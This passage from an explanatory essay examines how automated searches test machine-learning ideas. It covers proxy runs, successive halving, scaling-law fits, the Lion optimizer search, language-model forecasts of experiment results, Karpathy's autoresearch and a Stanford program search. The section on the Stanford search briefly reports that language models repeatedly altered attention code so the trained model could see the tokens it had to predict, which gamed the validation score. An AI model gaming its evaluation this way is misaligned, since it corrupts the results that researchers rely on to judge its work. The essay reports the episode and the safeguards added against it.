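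A search that tests ideas one at a time and multiplies their gains can also greatly overestimate the combined benefit. In this study, multiplying the individual improvements predicts a 21.7-fold saving over the LSTM, but the combined model achieved only a 7.9-fold saving.

### Extrapolating from several sizes

A laboratory can look for crossings by testing each recipe at several sizes and fitting a curve, known as a scaling law. A common form is

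loss = a / C^α + E

where C is compute, E is the floor, and the fit determines a, α and E. Unlike a test at one size, the curve can reveal that a losing recipe is catching up.

If the laboratory comparing recipes A and B already knows the floor, it can estimate both exponents from runs at x = 1 and x = 10, which together cost 11 times as much as the small run alone. With one run per point and a σ of 0.0014, as in the NanoGPT speedrun, the estimated crossing would typically be within about 15% of the true value of 117. With a σ of 0.0082, it would typically be within a factor of about two. Either estimate would be accurate enough to keep the laboratory from rejecting B. For 700 ideas, the cost would rise from about $2,200 to $24,000, which many groups could afford.

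Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws to their 25 datasets, and for the same compute none chose better than ranking the datasets at a single model size. A fit also has to estimate the loss floor, and an error there distorts the whole curve. Converting predicted loss into predicted accuracy added further error. The datasets' loss curves may also have crossed too rarely for the fits to help.

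One early scaling rule worked well for small models but poorly for large ones. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI fitted curves to fairly small models and concluded that extra compute should go mostly into larger models and much less into more data. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow equally. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the earlier error to using small models, leaving some parameters out of the count, and using a fixed warm-up period at the start of training. At the sizes in the original experiments, the two rules work about equally well. At the compute levels of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that following the old rule would have wasted a factor of 3.7 in compute, although they don't know how many developers actually followed it.

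### Reasoning and reinforcement learning

Testing ideas meant to improve reasoning on small models may reveal nothing, because small models cannot solve the problems at all. Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, tracked models of several sizes as they trained on the same data. On MATH500, a set of competition math problems, the larger models improved steadily, while the 1-billion-parameter model's scores fluctuated and fell overall. Developers therefore often test such ideas on models with up to 15 billion parameters, and a single run at 7 billion can cost more than $50,000.

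Scoring small models with a finer measure than accuracy can recover some of the information about how large ones will perform. Koh and colleagues had a leading model write out solutions, then measured how well the small model predicted the text. They gave more weight to tokens about which the leading model was confident, since these tend to carry the reasoning rather than the formatting. With this score, models below 100 million parameters correctly predicted which of two datasets would be better for a 1.2-billion-parameter model in 80.8% of pairs, using at most a hundredth of the compute of the best alternative. Khaddaj and colleagues found a similar result with ordinary loss. On two tests, small models that did no better than random guessing still had losses that closely tracked those of the large model.

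The evidence is weaker for difficult mathematics. The 80.8% comes from tests of science questions and common sense, because MATH500 was too noisy at those sizes. In the experiments that included MATH500, results from a 1-billion-parameter model could be used to predict how 13- and 32-billion-parameter models would improve with more of the same data, which is a different task from predicting which of two datasets is better. Magnusson and colleagues compared datasets on two mathematics benchmarks, but using small models' results to choose the better dataset was barely more accurate than guessing with any measure they tried. On two programming benchmarks, switching from accuracy to the probability of the correct answer raised the success rate of these choices from chance to about 80%.

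Reinforcement learning has its own version of the crossing problem. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on it, mostly with a model of 8 billion parameters that practised mathematics. They describe the share of problems solved, R, with an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling the method would eventually reach, C_mid is the compute at which it has made half its total gain, and B controls how steeply it climbs. A method that climbs quickly to a low ceiling will win a short test but lose a long one, and Khatri and colleagues found that this happens with popular methods.

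Most of the design choices they tested affected speed more than the ceiling, with some important exceptions. For example, computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. After combining the best choices into one recipe, they fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, and it closely predicted the result at 100,000.

This is good evidence that large reinforcement learning runs can be predictable, but the predictions extended only to twice the compute, with the model and training data fixed. They were also expensive, because the fits leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when progress is too irregular to be informative, and many of the comparisons used the first 8,000 GPU-hours to predict the next 8,000. At the $2 an hour assumed for an H100, 8,000 GPU-hours would cost $16,000, and these runs used newer, more expensive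 chips. A search could afford to test a few dozen ideas this way, but not thousands.

A curve that fits the observed results well may also be a poor guide to later ones. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted two curves to the scores of a 14-billion-parameter model during reinforcement learning. One levels off and the other rises indefinitely. Both matched the observed results well, but they would support different decisions about whether to pay for a run ten times as long.

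### Which kinds of idea transfer?

Small runs are probably a good guide to large differences between datasets and to modest changes within an existing architecture. They can also be a good guide to optimizers if someone tunes the settings at each size. They are least reliable for reinforcement learning methods whose performance levels off at different heights and for data meant to improve advanced reasoning.

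A small test may still pick an idea whose benefit grows with scale. The transformer was already well ahead of the LSTM at the smallest sizes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, so a search restricted to tiny models would have kept it, while greatly underestimating its benefit at scale. If most important ideas are like this, recipes such as B, which lose clearly at first and win later, may be too rare to worry about. Gundlach and colleagues say that some architectural ideas might behave like B, but they give no example.

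However, examples would be hard to find even if such ideas were common. Researchers usually try a new idea on a small model and drop it if it fails, so an idea like B would rarely reach a large model or a published paper. A study of inventions still in use would miss any that people wrongly abandoned.

Ideas found by automated search may also transfer less well to large models than people's ideas do. Researchers often have some reason to expect an idea to work in a large model. A search that selects only on scores from short, small runs will favour anything that improves those scores, including rapid early progress. Wen and colleagues found that many optimizers progress quickly at first and then stall. None of these studies tested large numbers of machine-generated ideas, so program search may have a lower success rate than they report.

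Retesting promising ideas on larger models identifies those that work only at small scale. It misses ideas that fail at small scale but would work at a larger one, because those ideas are not retested.

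## Can cheaper tests stand in for a full training run?

A laboratory that can't fully train a model for every idea can first give each idea a test that uses less compute, then continue testing only those that do well. The first test only has to keep the best ideas under consideration until a better test can identify them, so it doesn't have to predict the final loss.

### Successive halving

The standard procedure, successive halving, tests every candidate briefly, drops a fixed share (often two thirds, despite the name) and gives the survivors a longer test, repeating until one is left. The table shows the rounds for 81 candidates when a full test takes 81 units of compute. It also shows the reducible loss, the part above the floor, for two recipes as compute x increases. Recipe A, from the earlier example, has a reducible loss of 2.0 · x^(−0.10). Recipe C starts out worse but improves faster,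 with 2.2 · x^(−0.13).

| Candidates | Cost of each test | Cost of the round | Loss of A | Loss of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81 | 1 | 81 | 2.000 | 2.200 |
| 27 | 3 | 81 | 1.792 | 1.907 |
| 9 | 9 | 81 | 1.605 | 1.653 |
| 3 | 27 | 81 | 1.438 | 1.433 |
| 1 | 81 | 81 | 1.289 | 1.243 |

The five rounds take 405 units, while full tests of all 81 candidates would take 6,561, about 16 times as many. The saving grows with the number of candidates, because each round uses the same number of units and tripling the candidates adds only one round. If each longer test continues the earlier run instead of starting again, the total falls to 297.

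Now suppose that the other 79 candidates resemble A, with the same exponent and losses between 2.0 and 2.1 in the first round. Recipe C comes last in that round and is dropped, although it would have won if every candidate had been tested in full. C overtakes A only when tests reach 24 units. To keep C, the search would have to start with 27-unit tests, for a total of 4,374 units, two thirds of what testing every candidate in full would take. A well-known extension, Hyperband, is a compromise that runs the procedure several times, with fewer candidates and longer first tests each time. C can then survive, but only if it happens to be among the few candidates that start with a long test.

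Successive halving assumes that the eventual winner is already in the top third after the shortest test. When that assumption fails, the search's records don't reveal the mistake, because the rejected winner is never trained in full. A laboratory can check by fully training a few rejected candidates chosen at random. If they do about as well as the ones that were kept, the short test isn't selecting for anything useful.

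Noise harms the procedure less than crossing curves do. If 80 candidates are worthless and one is better by one standard deviation of the noise, σ, the good one has the highest score after one run only about 10% of the time. But it is in the top third about 72% of the time, and an idea that is better by 2σ is in the top third 94% of the time.

### Extrapolating from early training curves

Instead of ranking candidates by their current scores, a laboratory can predict where each one is heading. If the reducible loss follows a power law and the floor is known, tests at costs 1 and 3 are enough to predict the loss at 81:

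L(81) = L(3)⁴ / L(1)³

For recipe C this gives 1.907⁴ / 2.200³ ≈ 1.24, which is correct, so a search that ranked candidates by predicted loss would keep C. The method's weakness is that it raises L(3) to the fourth power, so an error of 1% in L(3) becomes an error of 4% in the prediction. That is about 0.05, which is as large as C's final lead over A.

Domhan, Springenberg and Hutter used extrapolation in 2015 to tune the settings of neural networks. Their program fitted several kinds of curve to the first part of a run and stopped the run if its estimated chance of beating the best result so far was below 5%. This roughly halved the time needed to find good settings. The program used extrapolation cautiously, only to recognise runs that were clearly losing.

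Language models pose an extra difficulty because their loss falls faster than the earlier curve suggests once the learning rate drops towards the end of training. Wen and colleagues also saw optimizers change rank in this phase. A fair comparison therefore needs short runs that each complete their own learning-rate schedule, so a longer test can't continue a shorter one. Successive halving then takes 405 units instead of 297.

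Any extrapolation assumes that the fitted curve will still describe the run after the last measurement. One sign that it won't is a prediction that keeps moving in the same direction as new measurements arrive. Another is that two kinds of curve fit the early results equally well but predict different final scores, as happened with the reinforcement learning scores in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*.

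### Neural architecture search

In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Zoph and Le trained one neural network to propose designs for others. The search trained 12,800 classifiers on a dataset of small images, using 800 GPUs, and the proposing network learned from their validation accuracy. A later paper from the same group reported that the search took 28 days, or 22,400 GPU-days.

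Most of that went on training each candidate from scratch. Pham, Guan and colleagues avoided this in *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (2018) by training one large network that contains every candidate as a part. To score a candidate, the system switches on the relevant part and uses its existing parameters. The whole search took less than 16 hours on one GPU.

Sharing parameters among candidate architectures is a useful shortcut only if it ranks them in the same order as training each one separately. Yu, Sciuto and colleagues compared the two rankings in *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search* (2020). Sharing distorted the order so much that the ranking no longer reflected the candidates' true performance. The leading search methods also did about as well, on average, as picking architectures at random.

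Li and Talwalkar had reached a similar conclusion a year earlier in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*. Random search that stopped poor runs early did at least as well as the method of Pham and colleagues on both benchmarks. However, random search did better still when it used shared parameters, so a poor ranking can be useful if it takes little enough compute to produce.

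Random search was hard to beat largely because people had designed the set of permitted architectures so well that most of them worked. The searches added little to what the designers already knew. This kind of architecture search has since largely given way to searches over whole programs, in which language models now usually propose the changes. These searches can change the data processing, loss function and optimizer as well as the architecture, so the candidates can't all take their parameters from a single large network.

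### How program search found Lion

The Lion optimizer is probably the best-known training method to come out of a program search. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) found it at Google and describe the search in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*. The search used no language model. It started with a short program for AdamW, the standard optimizer, and inserted, deleted or altered one statement at a time, using 45 common mathematical functions. Unlike in architecture search, random search was useless here, and the best of more than two million random programs was still far worse than AdamW.

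Each candidate optimizer trained a small model for up to 20 minutes on one TPU v2, an early-generation chip. A search used 100 of these chips for about three days and generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs. The system recognised nearly 90% of them, without running them, as equivalent to programs it had already scored, so only 20,000 to 30,000 needed a training run. Results varied a great deal between searches, so Chen and colleagues ran five and then started another round from the best program, using about 3,000 chip-days in total.

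The optimizer was meant for training runs more than 10,000 times larger than those 20-minute tests. To see whether progress carried over, the researchers also measured programs from two searches on a task about 500 times larger. In one search, results on the larger task began to worsen 15% of the way through, even though scores on the small task kept rising. In the other, this happened only after 90%, and that search's best program was better. Across 50 searches, half overfitted the small tasks early.

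Chen and colleagues dealt with this by what they call funnel selection. Programs that did well in the search moved on to a series of tasks with larger models and longer training, and the researchers simplified the ones that still looked good. The winning program contained an arcsine and a hyperbolic cosine that turned out to be unnecessary. It also divided a number by the square root of its own square, which is a roundabout way of taking its sign. The simplified rule is

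c = 0.9m + 0.1g

w ← w − η(sign(c) + λw)

m ← 0.99m + 0.01g

In this rule, w is a parameter of the model, g is its gradient, m is a running average of past gradients, η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. Because sign(c) is normally +1 or −1, each step moves every parameter by the same amount, apart from weight decay. Lion needs less memory than AdamW because it stores one running average per parameter instead of two.

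Funnel selection relies on some of the programs that win on small tasks also working on large ones, and here some did. Lion improved the accuracy of image classifiers by up to 2 percentage points and cut the compute needed to train image generators by a factor of up to 2.3. Google adopted it for a system that predicts ad clicks. Results for language models were weaker. Lion did about as well as AdamW or better, but on some large text datasets the difference was not statistically significant.

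Later comparisons do not show that Lion can replace AdamW for training language models. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Lion and other sign-based optimizers beat AdamW only on small models trained with large batches. Chen and colleagues had already reported that Lion's advantage grows with batch size. A 2025 survey, *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers*, adds that the abrupt switch between +1 and −1 in Lion's updates can stop some models from converging. People, rather than a program search, designed Muon, the newer optimizer used to train Kimi K2.

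*Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes a later evolutionary search that also produced sign-based updates, and treats this as independent evidence that they work. But the training runs in that search lasted only 500 steps. Both searches may have produced the same rule because it suits short runs, and the paper says that longer training needs investigation.

### Testing each candidate on part of the problem set

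AlphaEvolve also tests candidates in stages, which Novikov and colleagues call an evaluation cascade. The user supplies tests of increasing difficulty, and a candidate reaches each test only if it does well enough on the earlier ones. This quickly removes programs that crash or are hopeless. But the user has to choose the stages and pass marks in advance, and a pass mark that is too strict will also remove good programs that do badly on easy tests.

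*AdaEva* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adjusts how much testing each candidate gets based on the results so far. It studies searches for heuristics, such as rules for packing bins or planning routes, where a candidate's score is its average over dozens of sample problems. One version of the method uses successive halving, with more sample problems in each round. The other uses racing, which adds one problem at a time and drops a candidate only when a statistical test shows that it is worse than its rivals, so candidates that are too close to separate all stay in.

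The paper compared both versions with fixed rules that tested every candidate on one problem, or on a quarter, half or all of them. Within each setting, every method had the same total budget. In the paper's table, racing had the best average rank on new problems in 8 of 14 settings and one of the best two in 10 (the text gives 13). Testing every candidate on every problem, the usual practice, came last or second to last in 11. It gave the most precise scores, but it used so much of the budget on each candidate that the adaptive methods could examine 2.5 to 10 times as many.

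Partial testing assumes that the problems a candidate has been tested on are representative of the rest. In bin packing, the candidates ranked in the same order on every sample problem, so one problem was enough. In a set of 24 mathematical functions, the order varied, and searches that tested each candidate on only one problem scored 0.20, while every other method scored above 0.33 on the same measure. A laboratory can spot this failure before a search by scoring a few candidates on every problem and checking how well the rankings agree.

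None of these experiments involved training a model. When an experiment does, testing the model on fewer questions often saves little, because most of the money goes on training. Partial testing would help more in a search like the one for Lion if each optimizer had to train models on many tasks, since the search could then reject a bad optimizer after two or three.

### Predicting the result without a run

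The test that needs the least compute is asking a language model whether an idea will work. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers and asked language models which idea in each pair had done better. After training on 6,000 earlier pairs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was right on 77% of 1,585 test pairs. Without that training, it and other leading models scored about 50%. On a harder set of 45 pairs about language processing, the trained system scored 64.4%, compared with 48.9% for the majority vote of five experts.

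The comparison with experts rests on a difference of only seven pairs. The untrained models may also have been better than their scores suggest, because an answer counted as correct only if the model gave it with the ideas presented in both orders. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25% under that rule. The 77% is harder to interpret, since papers mostly report ideas that succeeded, and a model may learn what a successful paper's idea looks like. The system scored 63.6% on unpublished ideas, which is probably a better guide to its value in a search. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains much smaller, 8-billion-parameter models for the same task.

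Picking the better of two candidates is also easier than finding the best of many. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, used 18,438 pairs of programs that AI agents had written for machine learning competitions. The better of two models picked the winning program 61.5% of the time, but when it ranked a longer list, its first choice was the best program only 31.1% of the time. A knockout tournament among 16 candidates shows why accuracy drops. If each comparison is independently right 67% of the time, the best candidate wins all four rounds only 20% of the time, though this is still about three times the rate of a random choice.

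More recent models can predict both the direction and the size of an effect. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had models propose 288 changes to solutions for eight small competition tasks, ran each change once, and asked five models to predict the new score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82% of the changes, and its predictions had an R² of 0.49 with the measured effects, where 1 means a perfect linear relation and 0 means none. The weakest, Kimi K3, got the direction right for 69%, with an R² of 0.13.

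Bansal and colleagues note that, if effects are normally distributed, the idea with the highest prediction will on average achieve √R² of the best idea's gain, or 70% for an R² of 0.49. Training runs can do worse when they are noisy, as in the earlier example, where the noise was twice the spread of the ideas' true effects and one run per idea captured only about 45% of the possible gain. But this comparison overstates how useful the predictions are, because the researchers had asked for harmful changes in half the cases, which spread out the results and made them easier to predict. Results would be harder to predict in a search where every idea is a sensible attempt at a small improvement.

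The paper also reports that all the models underestimate large effects. Even Opus 5.5 predicts a change of only about 1.2 standard deviations when the measured change is 2. Some underestimation is appropriate, because an unsure forecaster should predict something closer to the average. A perfectly calibrated forecaster with an R² of 0.49 would predict about 1.0, so Opus 5.5's predictions are, if anything, slightly too extreme.

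Prediction accuracy varies by task, so failures are hard to anticipate. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 on one text classification task but 0.39 on identifying dog breeds. On the dog breed task, it predicted that stronger regularisation (a penalty on large parameters) would make the classifier much worse, but the change made it much better. Before trusting the predictions in a new area, a laboratory would need to run some of the ideas, including a few that the model predicts will do badly.

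Results from earlier experiments can help a language model rank untested changes much more accurately. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) assembled 2,653 experiments that had used about 172,000 GPU-hours, or some $340,000 at $2 an hour. The experiments covered training small language models from scratch, further training larger ones, and running finished models faster. Without any records, Claude Opus 5's rankings had an average correlation of 0.51 with the true order. Including past results from the same set-up in the prompt raised the correlation to 0.77. On one set-up, more reasoning raised it only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records raised it to 0.89 even at the lowest level of reasoning.

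Better rankings led to better choices. In that set-up, a 100-million-parameter language model, the predictor had to select 3 of 16 changes to run. Random selection fell short of the best available gain by 0.0132 bits per byte on average, compared with 0.0028 for Opus 5 without records and 0.0007 with them. Records from other set-ups also helped, but they can mislead. In one set-up that already used Muon, a simple statistical method predicted that a variant of Muon would help because similar changes had helped elsewhere, but the variant did harm. Opus 5 predicted the loss almost exactly from the description alone.

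A prediction can also draw on a very short run. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Research Preference Models*, using 1,000 pairs of programs from earlier searches by AI agents. Three leading models picked the more promising program 65% to 67% of the time just by reading the code and earlier results. When a model could spend five minutes on pilot experiments, accuracy rose to 79%, which was most of the improvement seen with four hours (84%).

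The pilots were reliable only if they kept the features that made a candidate good. Training for fewer passes over the data did little harm, but accuracy fell sharply when the model saved time by removing the learning-rate schedule or data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training examples). Pilots on the full dataset were also more reliable than those on a sample of it.

In 24-hour searches on 20 tasks, the ordinary search reached an average score of 0.684. Choosing among 15 candidates at each step raised this to 0.711 with predictions alone and to 0.729 with five-minute pilots. Both versions matched the ordinary search's final score after about 15 hours, but the improvement was barely statistically significant. Foster and colleagues also ran every candidate at each step, without counting the extra time, and kept the one with the best validation score. This reached 0.748, so even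 a perfect predictor of validation scores would not have improved this search much further.

Predicting results from a description might save good ideas that the other shortcuts would discard. Successive halving drops recipe C because of its low score in a short run, but a language model might predict from the description that C will do better in a longer one. Nobody has shown that language models can do this. The tasks that Bansal and colleagues used ran for at most 15 minutes, and the models that Wang, Liu and colleagues trained from scratch had between 100 and 190 million parameters. Correctly predicting the results of such small runs doesn't help if a full run would rank the ideas differently.

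## How well does program search work when every score is a training run?

No matter how many shortcuts a search uses, someone eventually has to train models to find out whether the search improves them. Two projects from early 2026 had language models propose ideas and scored each idea with a separate training run. In January, a Stanford experiment tested ideas in large batches. In March, Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, released a small program called autoresearch. Autoresearch is simpler, so it is a better starting point.

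### One file, one metric, five minutes

*autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026) gives an AI coding agent a small language model and the code that trains it. The agent may change anything in the file that contains the model, the optimizer and the training loop, but not the file that prepares the data and measures the score. The user writes a page of instructions in ordinary language. The agent then makes a change, trains the model for five minutes on one GPU, and compares the result with the best so far. It keeps the change if the score has improved, and otherwise discards it and tries something else.

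The score is the validation loss in bits per byte of text. Loss per token would be misleading if the agent changed the vocabulary, because a larger vocabulary divides the same text into fewer tokens that are each harder to predict. The fixed five-minute limit makes other changes comparable too. A larger model learns more from each training step but completes fewer steps, so it scores better only if the gain per step outweighs the lost steps. Karpathy notes that the time limit also prevents people with different hardware from comparing their results.

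An agent runs about 12 experiments an hour, at roughly 17 cents each if the GPU costs $2 an hour. *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Karpathy left an agent running for two days, and that it ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. The public version of autoresearch could fit only 576 five-minute runs into two days on one GPU. According to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, Karpathy's log of training records, he used a private version on a 12-layer model. *nanochat* (Karpathy, 2025), the larger project from which autoresearch takes its code, trains a model of that size in about five minutes on eight GPUs. The 700 runs therefore probably cost between $117 and $930, not counting the language model.

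Karpathy then applied the 20 changes to a 24-layer model. He measured how long eight GPUs took to train it to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on a combined score from 22 benchmarks. The time fell 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

The larger model takes about 24 times as long to train as the small one, so this result is a real, if modest, test of whether improvements carry over to larger scale. It is also unlikely to be due to chance. When Karpathy repeated the runs, the new recipe's benchmark score averaged 0.2690 over five runs, while the old recipe had averaged 0.2571 over seven, barely above GPT-2's 0.2565. Judging by the spread of those seven scores, the gap between the recipes is about four times its standard error. Most of the saving came from using 8% fewer training tokens per parameter.

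It is much less clear which of the 20 changes mattered. Each change saved an average of about 0.6% of the training time. If loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, as Qiu and colleagues assumed for their optimizers, that corresponds to a 0.03% change in loss, which is smaller than the noise of about 0.04% in the NanoGPT speedrun. Unless the gains were much larger in the small model, a single five-minute run couldn't have distinguished a typical change from luck. Probably a few changes produced most of the gain and some had no effect. To find out, Karpathy could remove each change in turn from the 24-layer recipe, but with five runs per test this would cost about $2,900, at least three times as much as the search.

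The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat’s leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026) describes two of the discoveries. The attention code lacked a scaling factor, and one group of parameters, the value embeddings, had no regularisation. Both sound like oversights in the existing code rather than new methods. Fixing them is still useful, and Karpathy had missed them while tuning this code by hand for some time.

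The same log of records includes improvements that this kind of search would miss. The largest saving before autoresearch came from a new dataset, which cut the time from 2.76 hours to 2.02. A contributor found it after Karpathy had tried several other datasets without success. The public version of autoresearch couldn't have made this change, because the data are in the file that the agent may not edit. An earlier saving of 5% came mainly from doubling the batch size (the amount of data in each training step). Karpathy had tuned the old batch size on 12-layer models, but 26-layer models did better with one twice as large. Training only 12-layer models would have given no reason to change it.

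### Is it just AutoML?

Karpathy concluded from the experiment that a swarm of agents could improve any metric that is "reasonably efficient to evaluate", or that has a proxy that takes less compute, such as training a smaller network. He expects every leading laboratory to have many agents tune small models and promote the best ideas to larger and larger ones. He conceded that this is more complex at scale, since his agent had only 630 lines of code to work on, but called the remaining work "just engineering".

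The first half of the claim is close to FunSearch's earlier requirement for an efficient evaluator. The second half is more doubtful, and the batch size in Karpathy's own project is a counterexample. He solved that case by deriving a formula for the best batch size at each depth, which is engineering of a kind, but someone first had to experiment on the larger model to notice that the old value was wrong.

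According to Kahn, some critics said that Karpathy had merely rediscovered part of AutoML, a set of methods that Google, Microsoft and others have used for years to choose data, architectures and settings automatically. Karpathy answered that older architecture search was "totally useless by comparison", because his system uses a language model that writes arbitrary code, learns from earlier experiments and can search the internet.

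The critics are right about the loop, which proposes a change, trains a model and keeps what scores well. Karpathy is right that the proposals come from a very different source, a language model. One could test whether its proposals are better by giving it and an ordinary tuning program the same code and the same number of runs. In Patel and Patel's first hotel-ranking campaign, random search did at least as well as the language model, but the model could change only the training objective. Autoresearch lets the model change much more, and a random edit to 630 lines of code would usually break the program.

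Autoresearch falls between a fixed search loop and an experiment-planning agent. Karpathy fixed the metric, the length of each run and the rule for keeping changes. The agent decides what to try and in what order, but has very little control over how to test its ideas. No separate program chooses which earlier attempts it sees, as one does in FunSearch. The rules don't require it to repeat a close result, and it can't run a slow-starting idea for an hour instead of five minutes. It also follows a single path, building each experiment on all the changes it has kept, including any it kept only because of a lucky score.

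### Testing ideas in batches

The Stanford experiment used a more conventional program search. Members of the group had earlier found that research ideas from language models often look convincing but fail when people carry them out. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore built an "automated executor" that turns ideas in ordinary language into code, runs the experiments and returns the scores.

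For each idea, a language model receives the description and the baseline code and writes ten versions of the edit in parallel. If a version can't be applied to the existing files, the model receives the error and revises that version, up to twice. The executor takes the first version that can be applied, waits for free GPUs and starts training.

An edit that fits the files may still implement the idea poorly. On one of the tasks, 84% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's ideas produced a valid score when it implemented them itself, but only 42% did when GPT-5 implemented them. An idea's score therefore depends on which model writes the code as well as on the idea and the random seed, and rerunning the same code with new seeds can't correct for a poor implementation.

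The researchers chose two tasks. In the pre-training task, each candidate trained a language model with 124 million parameters for 25 minutes, using code adapted from the NanoGPT speedrun. The score was 1 divided by the validation loss, so higher was better. In the post-training task, each candidate trained an existing model with 1.5 billion parameters to solve competition mathematics problems. The baseline was GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method in which the model attempts each problem several times and training favours the attempts that scored above the group's average. The score was the highest validation accuracy during the run.

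Both tasks needed protection against cheating. During development, the language models several times changed the attention code so that the model being trained could see the tokens it was supposed to predict. Si and colleagues then froze the evaluation settings and had the model predict one token at a time in the final validation. In the post-training task, they kept the validation code in a separate file that the executor could not open.

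The search was a fixed loop of ten rounds, with 80 ideas per round for pre-training and 50 for post-training. The ideas in the first round were all new. After that, the language model produced some ideas by combining earlier ones that had beaten the baseline. For the others, it received a random sample of earlier ideas and had to propose something completely different. The two methods started with equal shares, and the share produced by combining successful ideas gradually increased.

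For pre-training, the bill comes to

800 runs × 25/60 hours × 8 GPUs ≈ 2,700 GPU-hours

or about $5,300 at $2 per GPU-hour. Si and colleagues ran the search with three language models (Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5), so the total was about 8,000 GPU-hours and $16,000. The true cost was probably higher. In the search, the baseline reached a loss of 3.255 within 25 minutes, but on H100s it needed 35.9 minutes to reach 3.28, so the search presumably ran on faster and more expensive chips.

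At nearly $7 per candidate, a search with FunSearch's million candidates would cost about $6.7 million, but a university group could afford one with 800. Training was also fast, because 640 GPUs can train a whole round at once and finish ten rounds in little more than four hours.

### What the search found

| Task | Baseline | Best result of the search | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training (accuracy) | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
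| Pre-training (time to a loss of 3.28) | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The human result for post-training comes from a Stanford course in which students competed on the same task with the same time limit. The pre-training result is the public speedrun record as of December 2025.

Sonnet found the winning post-training method within three rounds. It removed two parts of GRPO, the correction for attempts made by a slightly older version of the model and the limit on the size of updates, and then tuned the settings of the simpler method. The search matched the best of a class of graduate students, which is more impressive than its 0.6-point lead. The lead means little because, even with 5,000 validation problems, the choice of problems alone would give each score a standard deviation of about 0.65 points.

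In pre-training, Opus reached a loss of 3.1407 in the last round by changing the architecture, using new settings, and averaging the parameters from several checkpoints. This made training 1.8 times as fast as the baseline, but the human record was more than nine times as fast as Opus's result.

The comparison with the record is a little unfair, since dozens of people had worked on the speedrun for a year and a half. But their work was public, and the language models may have seen some of it in training. METR (2026) classified all 77 records up to March 2026, by which time contestants had made training 31 times as fast. Shallow and moderate ideas, such as tuning a setting or adopting a new software library, accounted for a factor of about 21. Techniques taken directly from papers or libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing work 3.0, and inventions only 1.6. So to get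 much closer to the record, the search mostly needed to find and combine many known improvements, which didn't require great originality.

The executor may have made that difficult because it applied every idea to the original baseline code. To build on an earlier success, the language model had to describe the old changes again as well as the new one, and the implementing model had to write all of them from scratch. In the speedrun and in autoresearch, each improvement stays in the code. A search that allowed this would probably get further with the same 800 runs, although it would also keep more changes that don't help.

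Si and colleagues used a language model to classify every idea as a change to existing settings or a new algorithm. The table shows the best result of each kind.

| Model | Pre-training loss: settings | Pre-training loss: algorithms | Post-training accuracy: settings | Post-training accuracy: algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.195 | 3.170 | 50.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.208 | 3.208 | 69.4% | 67.4% |
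| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.147 | 3.141 | 50.4% | 61.6% |

The best new algorithm was at least as good as the best change to settings in every case except Sonnet's post-training ideas. But in pre-training, new algorithms were worse on average. GPT-5's averaged a loss of 3.894, compared with 3.254 for its changes to settings and 3.255 for the baseline. In post-training, the two averages differed by at most 3.4 points, and Opus's new algorithms did better on average than its changes to settings. More surprisingly, Opus's best change to settings achieved about 95% of its total improvement in pre-training. Some ideas may be miscategorized, but if the sorting is roughly right, the baseline was badly tuned and much of the search's success came from tuning it. Wen and colleagues also found badly tuned baselines behind published claims about optimizers.

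A weak baseline also makes noise almost irrelevant. The improvement in loss was 0.114, about 80 times the standard deviation between runs in the speedrun, so one run is enough to detect it. A search that ran each candidate once would have been almost useless near the speedrun record, where a gain can be smaller than the noise.

Feedback from earlier rounds seems to have helped. When GPT-5 wrote 240 pre-training ideas without seeing any results, the best of them was clearly worse than the best from three rounds of search with 80 ideas each. Gideoni and colleagues, by contrast, found that simple sampling often did as well as elaborate search on mathematical problems. The GPT-5 result is a single comparison with one model, the type of evidence that Oved and colleagues found unreliable.

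More rounds of search didn't reliably help. Only Opus kept improving throughout the search, while Sonnet and GPT-5 levelled off early. For those two models, most of the later GPU-hours brought no improvement, and a person watching the results might have stopped the search or changed its direction.

### Training the model that proposes the ideas

Si and colleagues also tried to train a language model to produce better ideas. They used reinforcement learning on Qwen3-30B, an open model, with the score of each executed idea as the reward and zero for ideas that failed to run. Each training step needed a batch of experiments. For pre-training, a batch ran 128 ideas on eight GPUs each, for a total of 1,024 GPUs. If every run lasted the full 25 minutes, the 68 batches took about 29,000 GPU-hours, about 11 times as many as one of the evolutionary searches.

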